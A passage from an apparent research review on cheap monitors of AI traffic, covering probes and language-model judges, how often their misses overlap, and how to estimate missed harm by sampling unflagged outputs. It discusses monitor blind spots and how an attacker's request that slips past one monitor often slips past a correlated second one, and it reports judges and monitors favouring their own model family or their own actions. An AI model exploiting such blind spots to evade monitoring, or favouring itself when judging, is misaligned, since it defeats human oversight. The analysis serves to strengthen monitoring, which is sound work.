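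The refusal rate also doesn't measure misses. Only the probe checked the other 94.5% of traffic, and a harmful exchange that it scored low would look like all the rest. Topic filters that use little compute can have the same problem. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cite OpenAI systems in which a fast classifier first decides whether a conversation concerns biology. If the classifier misses a biology conversation, the system never runs the more careful check on it.

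### Judging one step at a time

A monitor meant to stop an agent before it acts must judge an incomplete record. Yeadon and colleagues tested how much accuracy monitors lose as a result. They asked eight language models to find reasoning errors in 237 numbered solutions to 79 hard physics questions. In one condition, the monitor read the whole solution. In another, it judged each step in turn, seeing only the solution up to that step, and a single alarm flagged the whole solution.

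On average, the monitors missed 42% of flawed solutions when they worked step by step and 38% when they read the whole solution. False alarm rates varied far more between models. Specificity, the share of sound solutions left unflagged, ranged from 0.967 for Fable 5 to 0.178 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheaper and weaker model. DeepSeek flagged 85.7% of all solutions, including about 82% of the sound ones and, by implication, about 90% of the flawed ones, so it flagged sound solutions almost as often as flawed ones.

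A monitor that seems tolerable on single steps can be useless on a long task, because false alarms add up over repeated steps, just as a judge's errors do over repeated red-teaming attempts. If a solution has ten independent steps and the false alarm rate is 16% per step, about 82% of solutions will have at least one false alarm, compared with only 3% if the rate is 0.3% per step.

DeepSeek flagged even more solutions (94.5%) when it read them whole, with a specificity of only 0.078, so the step-by-step format wasn't the main cause of its false alarms. A cheap model can thus be a poor monitor because it flags almost everything. Its high recall would put it at the top of any ranking that ignored false alarms, but reviewers who had to read every alarm would save almost no work.

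Step-by-step monitoring may not be cheap either, because it needs a separate call for every step. These were ordinary physics mistakes, so the figures may not apply to agents that do harm deliberately.

### The case for reading everything cheaply

The strongest reason to use a cheap monitor is that it can read all traffic. If a developer can spend only 1% of the main model's running cost on monitoring, a language model as expensive as the main model could read only 1% of conversations. In DeepMind's tests, Flash and the redesigned probe both caught 91% of short attacks. Flash would catch 0.9% of such attacks if it read a random 1% of traffic, while the probe would catch 91% by reading all of it. Running the expensive monitor on a small random sample is still useful for discovering kinds of failure that the probe can't recognise, but it can't stop most attacks.

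Probes also produce a score at every token, so they can stop an answer before the model finishes it. They sometimes have better information than a monitor that reads text. In *Telling FIBS*, probes beat every text monitor that saw only the agent's actions, at a fraction of the cost. However, false alarms may be a problem in real use.

The Reflection AI probe is a recent example of a cheap monitor that beats expensive ones on some tasks. Alfano and colleagues divided long agent conversations into short passages and compared the probe with Kimi K3, a large language model. At the 5% setting, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. At the 1% setting, they caught 65.0% and 27.7%. The probe's lead was much smaller in detecting whether a conversation contained any harm. At the 5% setting, it caught 94.1% of harmful conversations and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%, so the probe's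 main advantage was in locating the harm.

The comparison also favours the probe somewhat. Another language model labelled both the training and test passages using a detailed set of policy questions. The probe learned from over a million of these labels, while Kimi K3 got a general description of the policy and one call per passage. The researchers also excluded passages from the test that the labelling model couldn't classify, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

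On single requests from another benchmark, language models did better at low false alarm rates. At the 1% setting, the probe caught 68% of harmful requests and flagged 2% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 58% and flagged 0.13%. The probe also slowed Beam's output by 4.8% with 64 users at once when it shared the model's four GPUs. Giving the probe its own fifth GPU reduced the slowdown to 0.6%, but that requires 25% more GPUs.

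Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam, without letting the attacker adapt to the probe. The success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% if every attack the probe flagged by the end of the response counts as blocked. But the probe missed at least one successful attack for each of 16 harmful behaviours, almost a fifth of the 88 tested.

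## Does a second cheap check catch the first one's misses?

A developer who knows that a cheap monitor misses some harm can add a second one and investigate anything that either flags. This may still cost far less than having a large language model read all the traffic. It works if the two monitors miss different cases. If they miss the same ones, the second monitor adds cost but no protection, and their agreement makes the missed cases look safe. A case that two checks get wrong in the same way is called a shared error.

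### How misses overlap

Suppose one check misses a share p₁ of harmful cases and another misses a share p₂. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the checks err independently and rises as their misses coincide more often. The share of harmful cases that both miss is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the rate at which both checks would miss if their misses were independent. The second follows from the definition of correlation. If each check scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the covariance of the two scores is the rate at which both miss, minus p₁p₂. Dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives the correlation, r. Solving for the rate at which both miss then gives the formula.

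For checks that miss 10% and 5% of harmful cases, the results are:

| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Caught if one flag is enough | Caught if both must flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.69 (complete overlap) | 5% | 95% | 90% |

Even with a correlation of 0.3, both checks miss the same case five times as often as they would if their misses were independent. This joint miss rate can't exceed 5%, because that is the better check's own miss rate.

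The last column describes a simple two-stage screen, in which both monitors must flag a case. Overlap helps a little there, because each monitor misses fewer of the cases the other catches. Independence matters when one flag is enough, but that arrangement also produces more false alarms. Two monitors that each flag 1% of harmless conversations may together flag up to 2%.

A correlation averaged over all harmful cases can hide a complete blind spot. Suppose neither of two monitors can detect one kind of harm, which makes up 5% of harmful cases, and each independently misses 5% of the rest. Each monitor then misses 9.75% of harmful cases, the correlation between their misses is 0.49, and 5.2% of cases get past both. Adding ten more monitors with the same blind spot would still leave about 5% undetected.

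### Pairs of models judging the same claims

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to examine why pairs of models share errors. The study tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets of true and false claims, including number comparisons, common misconceptions and statements about whether a film review was positive. Pairing the models on each dataset gave 498 combinations. The study counted a shared error whenever both models in a pair accepted a false claim.

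The researchers judged each claim in two ways, by the model's own yes-or-no answer and by a linear probe on its activations. The models answered yes far too often, so both answers in a pair were yes for 30.2% of false claims. For a fairer comparison, the researchers moved each model's threshold until its answers accepted as many claims as its probe did. Both answers in a pair were then wrong on 13.3% of false claims, and both probes in a pair were wrong on 9.1%.

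Nearly all of that improvement came from higher accuracy. The overlap expected by chance, p₁p₂, fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation hardly changed (4.0% to 3.7%). The correlation was 0.25 for answers and 0.28 for probes. With another type of probe, shared errors fell from 14.5% to 8.8%, again with no gain in independence. The probes were trained on labelled claims and the models answered without any such training, so these results compare two practical options and are only weak evidence about activations themselves.

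Even with probes, a second check was much less useful than its accuracy would suggest. It disagreed with the more accurate probe on only about 40% of that probe's errors. Both checks made the other 60%, so a developer who investigated only disagreements would never have looked at them.

### Shared errors that show up without an answer key

Measuring these rates requires correct labels, which a company seldom has for its live traffic. Gorbett and colleagues partly got around this by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, which can be counted without knowing which claim is false.

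Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim. The test finds those 6, so the shared error rate must be at least 6%. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That model's answers are consistent, so on their own they look the same as correct answers.

No statistic computed from the answers alone can recover those cases, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" on a pair would turn agreement on the truth into a shared mistake without changing the models' answers. With the thresholds adjusted as before, the test found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers, depending on the dataset, and between 5% and 77% of those in the probes. It finds the fewest in the models developers would most like to use, because a model that has learned to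 answer opposites consistently can be wrong without contradicting itself. The test also depends on well-formed pairs, because accepting both claims is correct if both are true.

The natural pair of claims for testing a monitor would be "this conversation is harmful" and "this conversation is harmless". A monitor that can't detect some kind of harm will probably answer no to the first and yes to the second every time, so the test would miss the blind spots that matter most here. It is better suited to finding monitors that answer yes to almost anything.

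Confidence scores help somewhat in finding the remaining errors. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that two probes had both accepted by the confidence of the less certain probe. In the least confident tenth, 23% of claims were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. Ranking the claims with probes trained only to tell true from false worked better than using a program trained specifically to spot shared errors. A more accurate check was best at finding errors that two weaker checks had both missed.

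### Better models make more similar mistakes

Two large studies from 2025 suggest that overlap grows as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used recorded answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and about 12,000 questions, and HELM covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on HELM, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were also correlated in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

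Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each shared feature contributed to agreement on wrong answers. On HELM, agreement rose by 2 points when two models had the same developer, and by about 13 points when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Among the Hugging Face models, a shared developer added 7 points, a shared architecture added 8, and the same increase in accuracy added 5. Using models from different developers therefore makes their errors somewhat more varied, especially among open models, but two strong models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. One pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

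Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so raw agreement makes good models look alike. Their measure, CAPA, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where the observed agreement uses the probabilities that each model gives to every answer option. Zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its own band. Similarity was clearly higher in the more accurate bands. Harder questions explained only a little of the trend.

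In the same study, nine models graded free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for the graded models' actual accuracy (correlations between 0.35 and 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

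Neither paper shows that adding a second check becomes less worthwhile in absolute terms. Kim and colleagues measured whether two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A yes-or-no monitor has only one way to miss, so the rate at which both monitors miss matters more. That rate can fall even as the correlation between their misses rises. If two checks each miss 20% of cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, 8.8% of cases get past both. If better versions each miss 10% with a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, but the second check catches only 45% of the first one's misses, down from 56%. Kim and colleagues also point out that some wrong options are nearly right and that accurate models may be especially likely to choose them, which would produce similar mistakes even if the models were not otherwise alike.

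### A different design with the same mistakes

A second check might be more independent of the first if it works in a different way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with two decision models, Jev from TypeSafe and Decider from Perplexity. A decision model gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, whereas a language-model judge usually reasons before it answers. The paper compared both decision models with cheap language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 grading decisions that people had also made, in nine sets drawn from seven benchmarks.

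The decision models did very well as replacements for the language models, which cost 16 to 357 times as much. Each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. But they were disappointing as a source of second opinions. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets, 84 in all, and looked up the three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of those 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's mistake. If the errors were independent, about 50% would have done so, judging by how often each language model gave the same wrong grade to other items with the same criterion and human grade. For Decider's errors, 86.5% of the verdicts repeated the mistake, compared with an expected 48%.

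This limits the gain from two-stage grading, in which the decision model's confident verdicts stand and a language model settles the rest. Such a system can be more accurate than its language model only if the decision model is confident and right on some items that the language model would have got wrong. With Jev, such items were scarce. Decider was already the most accurate single judge on six of the nine sets, which also limited the gain. Across all the conditions tested with cheap language models, two-stage grading beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold with hindsight. When they chose it on separate data in the main experiment, the version starting with Jev did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine sets. With more expensive language models in the second stage, two-stage grading beat the best judge available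 at either price by at most 1.7 points.

In the main experiment, though, two-stage grading matched the best language model for less than half its cost on seven sets with Jev and six with Decider. This is a good result for a developer who only wants the same grades for less money.

Some of these errors may come from the human labels or the written criteria rather than from the judges. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on sets with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. Jev and the language models also gave lower marks than people did on six of the seven sets that used graded scales, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. If so, clearer instructions might fix the difference, but adding another judge with the same instructions would not.

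### Larger panels and averaged forecasts

If two checks overlap, a developer could try nine. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people. When k judges have errors with an average correlation r, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

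independent judges. The measured correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

All nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of the pairs. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time, so unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people found hard to agree on, which probably raised these figures. Finding the best judge also requires labelled data, and a developer without any may reasonably prefer the vote.

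*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows why correlations between pairs of models are not enough to predict how often a large group will all fail. A system that picks one of its members' answers must fail whenever every member is wrong. On 330 competition mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 developers all failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Seventeen is a small count, but the result is what we would expect if a few problems defeat every model, like the 5% of harmful cases in the earlier example.

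*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured the correlation between forecasting errors in three older models. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Averaging three equally accurate forecasts reduces the typical error by only 8% when the correlation is 0.77, compared with 32% when it is 0.2, which is within the range Spiro cites for human forecasters.

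The 0.77 probably overstates how much the models share flaws. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and outcomes are partly luck. Two excellent forecasters who give an event a 30% chance will both be 70 points too low if it happens. The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared flaw. All three models rated events as too likely, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts can't remove the bias.

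### The value of mixing developers

Designers of model panels often recommend choosing models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues found that this lowered the correlation between probe errors, from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but shared errors only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type of probe, shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two of the five families contained a single, less accurate model, which made the cross-family pairs look worse than they should. Leaving those models out removed the rise but didn't produce a clear benefit. Shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so knowing that two models came from different families barely helped predict how many errors they shared.

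Part of the reason is that these probes were wrong about 20% of the time, and at that rate chance alone produces about half of the overlap. More accurate checks overlap very little by chance, so correlation matters more. If one monitor misses 10% of harmful cases and a second misses 5%, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts joint misses by almost a quarter, from 2.9% to 2.2%. That benefit disappears if the less similar second monitor is also less accurate and misses about 7.7% on its own.

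That gain depends on a change of developer lowering the correlation as much as it did for Gorbett and colleagues, and it may not. Among 15 recent models, Chen found average error correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mixture of easier tests, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder one. The most direct test of the gain is Jha's (2026) *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, which used 24 open models from nine separately trained lines to detect deliberately planted flaws in code written by other models. With skill held equal, a partner from another line improved detection no more than one from the same line, and no method it tested for choosing panels by low correlation beat the single best monitor on new data.

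Jha also explains why choosing monitors that disagree can backfire. Good monitors agreed because they found the same real flaws, while weak ones disagreed largely because they made different mistakes. A panel chosen for low agreement may therefore be a panel of poor monitors. These patterns also depend on which models are in the study. With 22 monitors, Jha found significantly more agreement between monitors from the same line than between those from different lines, but the difference was no longer significant once two more monitors were added.

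The case for keeping a monitor separate from the model it checks is stronger. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks and judge their own and one another's solutions. They measured the benefit of a checker as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the solver's accuracy. This benefit was largest when solver and checker came from different families and smallest when a model checked itself. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their relatives. Within and across families, the more a solver's answers resembled the checker's, the more wrong answers the checker accepted.

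Later work mostly finds the same effect in a milder form. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used recent Claude, Gemini and GPT models as judges and found them modestly more lenient towards unacceptable answers from their own model family, though not enough to change the ranking of the models. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that monitors rate an action more favourably when they recognise it as their own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews earlier work and describes models' preference for their own writing as real but small, uneven and largely a matter of style.

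Using a more diverse set of models seems worthwhile when it doesn't reduce accuracy. In Chen's tests, a group of models with less similar errors beat repeated answers from one equally good model. If a developer has to choose between a better monitor and a more different one, the better one is usually safer, unless tests on the same cases show that the more different monitor catches what the better one misses.

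### From fixed claims to live monitoring

The formula and its limits apply to any two checks, but the measured percentages may not hold for monitoring. Gorbett and colleagues used short, fixed claims with known answers, turned off the models' reasoning, and paired answers with answers and probes with probes. A monitor reads long conversations in which harm is rare, and often reads text that a related model wrote. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may be more correlated in this setting, but they haven't tested it. Their results also don't show how much a probe's errors overlap with those of a language model that reads the text, the pairing that developers use in many two-stage screens.

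Overlapping misses do more harm when someone is attacking the system. An attacker who has found a request that gets past the monitor with the 10% miss rate will also get past the other one 5% of the time if the two monitors' misses are independent, and 25% of the time if the correlation is 0.3. An attacker who looks for requests that confuse language models in general may succeed even more often, because ordinary traffic contains few such requests and a correlation measured on it could understate the overlap.

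The miss rates of two checks on a particular kind of harm can be enough to show whether pairing them would work, even without measuring how their errors correlate. In Google DeepMind's tests on long cyberattack prompts, the attention probe missed 88% and the small language model Flash Lite missed 55%. These rates add up to 143%, so at least 43% of the attacks must get past both checks, however different their errors are. The redesigned probe missed only 3%, so pairing it with Flash Lite would leave at most 3% undetected, even though both belong to the Gemini family.

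## How can the misses of a cheap check be measured?

The researchers at Google DeepMind could calculate those miss rates because they knew which of their test prompts were attacks. A company that monitors live traffic doesn't know in advance which outputs are harmful. It can count false alarms by having people read the flagged outputs, but the misses are among the unflagged ones, which usually nobody reads. To measure the misses, experts have to read a random sample of the unflagged outputs too, and the sample has to be large if harm is rare.

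### Verification bias

Doctors have the same problem with screening tests. They usually recommend a biopsy only to patients whose screening result looks abnormal, so most of the cancers that screening misses are in people who never have a biopsy. A study that counts only patients with biopsies will therefore overstate how well the screening finds cancer. Statisticians call this verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published the standard correction for it in 1983.

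*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a made-up example in which a scan looks abnormal in 100 of 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of those 100 and find cancer in 50. They biopsy only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5. The scan therefore caught 50 of the 55 cancers found by biopsy, or 91%.

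The correction applies the biopsy results in each group to the whole group:

cancers with an abnormal scan ≈ 100 × 50/75 ≈ 67

cancers with a normal scan ≈ 400 × 5/40 = 50

By this estimate, the scan caught 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. The uncorrected figures also make the scan look more prone to false alarms than it is. Only 58% of healthy patients who had biopsies had a normal scan, but the corrected figure for all healthy patients is 91%.

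The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy are no more likely to have cancer than those who didn't. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) notes that researchers can't test this with the data they have. If the 40 patients with normal scans had biopsies because they felt ill, cancer was probably more common among them than among the other 360. A company that reads unflagged outputs only when a user complains has the same problem. If it picks which unflagged outputs to read at random, the assumption holds by design.

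A weaker check on the negative cases causes a similar error. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a quick test for elbow fractures. Patients who tested positive had an X-ray. Most of those who tested negative got a phone call 7 to 10 days later instead, but 181 had an X-ray. The X-rays showed that a negative result was less reliable than the study had reported and fell short of the 97% reliability that doctors wanted. A company would make the same mistake if it had experts read the flagged outputs and assumed that the others were harmless unless somebody complained.

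Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had unrecognised verification bias. A later review of 112 studies in major journals found the bias in 54%.

### A million outputs

Suppose an AI system produces a million outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. A cheap screen flags 10,000 outputs, including 600 of the harmful ones, and human reviewers confirm 570 of those. An audit of the flagged outputs would show that the reviewers caught 95% of the harmful outputs among them. But the whole system caught only 57% of all harmful outputs. Perfect reviewers would have raised that only to 60%, because they never saw the 400 harmful outputs that the screen missed.

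Those 400 are about 0.04% of the 990,000 unflagged outputs. If experts check a random 1,000 unflagged outputs, they will find none of the missed cases about two times in three. The company would then estimate its misses as follows:

| Missed cases in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated misses in all unflagged outputs | Estimated share of harmful outputs that the screen flags |
|---|---|---|---|
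| 0 | 67% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 990 | 38% |
| 2 | 5% | 1,980 | 23% |

The true figures are 400 misses and 60% of harmful outputs flagged, and no sample of 1,000 can produce them. This error is only sampling noise, so a larger sample would shrink it. But most companies that tried this once would find no misses and might conclude that their screen has none. By the rule of three, a clean sample of 1,000 shows only that at most about 0.3% of unflagged outputs are harmful. That allows for almost 3,000 misses, in which case the screen would be flagging only 17% of harmful outputs.

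Experts would have to read about 7,400 unflagged outputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case. To estimate the number of misses with a standard error of 20%, they would need to find about 25, which means reading about 62,000 unflagged outputs, six times as many as the screen flagged.

Cronin and Vickers show the same instability in medical studies. If the 40 biopsies in their example had found 2 cancers instead of 5, the corrected figure would have been 77% instead of 57%. It would have been 87% with 1 cancer and 100% with none. They also found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected figure of 100% because it had found no missed cases. One missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. The corrected figure was much more stable in a heart disease study that had found 32 missed cases. It was 65%, and would have stayed between 62% and 68% with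 anywhere from 25 to 40 missed cases.

In a simulated screening study of 5,000 people, Cronin and Vickers verified 10% of the results, mostly the abnormal ones. After they corrected for this uneven verification, the 95% confidence intervals for the test's accuracy contained the true value only 77% of the time. A company that samples its unflagged outputs should therefore report how many missed cases it found along with the corrected percentage.

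### When nobody can observe the outcome

Experts can still read an unflagged output months later if the company has kept it. In other settings, the decision itself prevents anyone from learning whether it was right. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail can't find out whether that person would have returned to court if released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

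*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) illustrates the problem with small loans. If an AI system would reject an applicant whom a loan officer approved, the lender can check whether the applicant repaid. If the system would approve an applicant whom the officer rejected, there is no repayment record because no loan was made. If the system would approve 100 such applicants, anywhere from none to all of them might have defaulted, and without further assumptions or experiments the lender can only report that range.

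A monitor that blocks requests creates a partial version of this problem. If the system refuses a request before the model answers, the company can't tell whether the answer would have been harmful. It can have the model write the answer anyway and pay reviewers to label it without showing it to the user, but it still can't find out what the user would have done with the answer.

### Correcting a cheap judge

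Many companies want to know how often a model's outputs are unsafe, and have a cheap language model judge all of them. The judge's errors bias the result. Experts can correct this bias by judging a random sample of the same outputs:

corrected estimate = judge's average over all outputs + average of (expert − judge) on the sample

Each verdict is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. If the judge labels too many outputs unsafe, the second term is negative and lowers the estimate.

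Suppose experts and the judge both check the same 400 outputs. The experts mark 36 as unsafe and the judge marks 50, with 22 false alarms and 8 misses. The judge's unsafe rate on the sample is therefore too high by 14/400, or 3.5 percentage points. If the judge marks 12% of all outputs as unsafe, subtracting 3.5 points gives a corrected estimate of 8.5%. The experts' labels alone would give an estimate of 36/400, or 9%.

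The corrected figure is only slightly more precise. From the experts' labels alone, the standard error is

√(0.09 × 0.91/400) ≈ 1.43 points

In the corrected estimate, the noise comes from the 30 outputs on which the experts and the judge disagree:

√((30/400 − 0.035²)/400) ≈ 1.36 points

This assumes that the judge has scored so many outputs that its average is almost exact. The company would get the same improvement from 44 more expert labels, or about 11%. The gain is small because the 30 disagreements are almost as many as the 36 unsafe outputs, so the judge's error is almost as hard to measure as the unsafe rate.

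The company can get more out of the same judge by giving it less weight:

corrected estimate = experts' average + λ × (judge's average over all outputs − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the first formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves the judge out. The best weight is the covariance between the two sets of verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. In this example it is about 0.54, which gives an estimate of 8.7% with a standard error of 1.12 points. Matching that standard error without the judge would take about 63% more expert labels. The usual formulas for these standard errors are large-sample approximations, as *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out, so the gain may be different with very few expert labels.

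### Why the sample has to be random

In a random sample, the average of (expert − judge) equals the judge's true average error, apart from sampling noise. Adding it to the judge's average therefore gives the right answer on average, however bad the judge is. This isn't true if the experts see only flagged outputs. In the example, they would find that 28 of the judge's 50 flags were right, and the company would estimate that 56% of 12%, or 6.7%, of outputs are unsafe. The experts would never see the 8 misses, however many flagged outputs they checked.

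The formula became popular in machine learning through *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023). *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the formula is identical to an estimator that survey statisticians published in 1976, and that the weighted version is also a standard survey method. In both fields, the guarantee comes from how researchers draw the sample and doesn't depend on the quality of the predictions.

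The experts don't have to check every output with the same probability. A more general formula is

(1/N) Σ [judgeᵢ + (cᵢ/πᵢ) × (expertᵢ − judgeᵢ)]

where N is the number of outputs, cᵢ is 1 if an expert checked output i and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability of choosing that output for a check. If an output had a one in ten chance, its difference counts ten times, to make up for similar outputs that nobody checked. Statisticians call this augmented inverse propensity weighting. If every output has the same chance, it reduces to the simpler formula. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, show that prediction-powered inference belongs to this family. They also extend it from averages to a classifier's true and false positive rates, so a company could use it to estimate a monitor's recall directly.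 They tried it on simulated data and wine ratings, where the outcomes were probably much less rare than serious harm.

*Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that a poor judge makes these estimates less precise but doesn't bias them. This protection against bias fails if some outputs have no chance of being checked. When πᵢ is zero for every unflagged output, the sum never includes a correction for a miss, and the company's estimate again has verification bias.

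*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a method for testing whether a new version of a model is worse than the old one. The tester runs both versions on the same cases and pays for expert labels only where their results differ, because cases where they agree add nothing to the difference. A cheap judge can direct the experts towards suspicious disagreements, provided that every disagreement keeps at least a minimum chance of being labelled. A biased or outdated judge can then waste money but can't invalidate the result. The method is an efficient way to show that an update did no damage, but it gives no information about harmful behaviour that both versions share.

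The correction can also go wrong when a company compares two models, even with a random sample. Suppose two models are both unsafe 10% of the time. The judge's estimates are 13% for the old one and 7% for the new one, perhaps because it scores the new one's style more favorably. If the company pools equal numbers of expert labels from both models, the errors cancel and the correction is zero. The new model then looks 6 points safer, even though the two are equally safe. Mozer derives this bias for experiments that compare two groups and shows that more labels don't reduce it. The company can avoid it by calculating a separate correction for each model, which leaves fewer labels for each correction.

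Another method estimates the true unsafe rate from the judge's two error rates. In the example, the judge flags 28 of 36 unsafe outputs (78%) and 22 of 364 safe ones (6%). If f is the true unsafe rate, the judge should flag 0.78f + 0.06(1 − f) of all outputs. Setting this equal to the 12% it actually flags gives f ≈ 8.3%, close to the other estimates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a version that allows the judge's accuracy to vary between groups of outputs. Reusing old error rates without new expert labels is risky because the rates may change when users or attackers change their behavior.

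### How many expert labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on these savings. Let ρ be the correlation between the experts' verdicts and the judge's. No unbiased method that combines a random sample of expert labels with yes-or-no verdicts from a judge can make each expert label worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without the judge, however many outputs the judge reads. They also proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. A judge that is no better at its task than the model is at its own can therefore at most halve the number of expert labels. This is often the situation when a developer tests a new model that is better than any available judge.

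The 400-output example falls just outside that condition, because the judge agrees with the experts on 92.5% of outputs and the model is safe on 91%. For such cases, Dorner and colleagues put the maximum gain at a factor of 2/ε, where the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model and ε is no greater than 1. Here the judge errs on 7.5% of outputs and the model on 9%, so the limit is 2.4, and the best weight gives a gain of 1.63. To cut the number of expert labels by a factor of ten, a judge would have to make no more than a fifth as many mistakes as the model.

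Few judges can do that when harm is rare. In the million-output example, the screen makes 9,800 mistakes (9,400 false alarms and 400 misses), while the model produces 1,000 harmful outputs. The squared correlation between the screen's flags and actual harm is about 0.035. If experts checked a random sample of all the outputs, using the flags to correct the estimate would improve it about as much as labeling 4% more outputs.

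High agreement between a judge and the experts doesn't show that the judge is useful. If 5% of a model's outputs are unsafe, a judge that rates every output safe agrees with the experts 95% of the time but saves no expert labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that at any level of agreement below 100%, some judges save no labels.

In the paper's experiments, the best possible gain stayed below a factor of two on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a chatbot test, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. On MMLU, this raised the gain slightly above two when Llama 3.1 405B judged a somewhat weaker model, but the gain stayed below two when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5. In the earlier studies the paper cites, gains rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%. These models are now old, but the mathematical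 limit applies equally to new ones.

The limit of two may not hold when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge. It also assumes that the experts' sample is drawn evenly from all outputs. Testers can instead divide the outputs into groups and sample each at a different rate, but Dorner and colleagues found that adding a judge to such a sample rarely more than doubled its value for the strongest models.

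The correction is still worth using when the judge is already running, because it removes the bias and, with the best weight, rarely makes the estimate less precise. It also kept one benchmark predictor accurate on models stronger than its source models. But a corrected judge usually can't replace most of a company's experts.

### Monitoring a model with few labels

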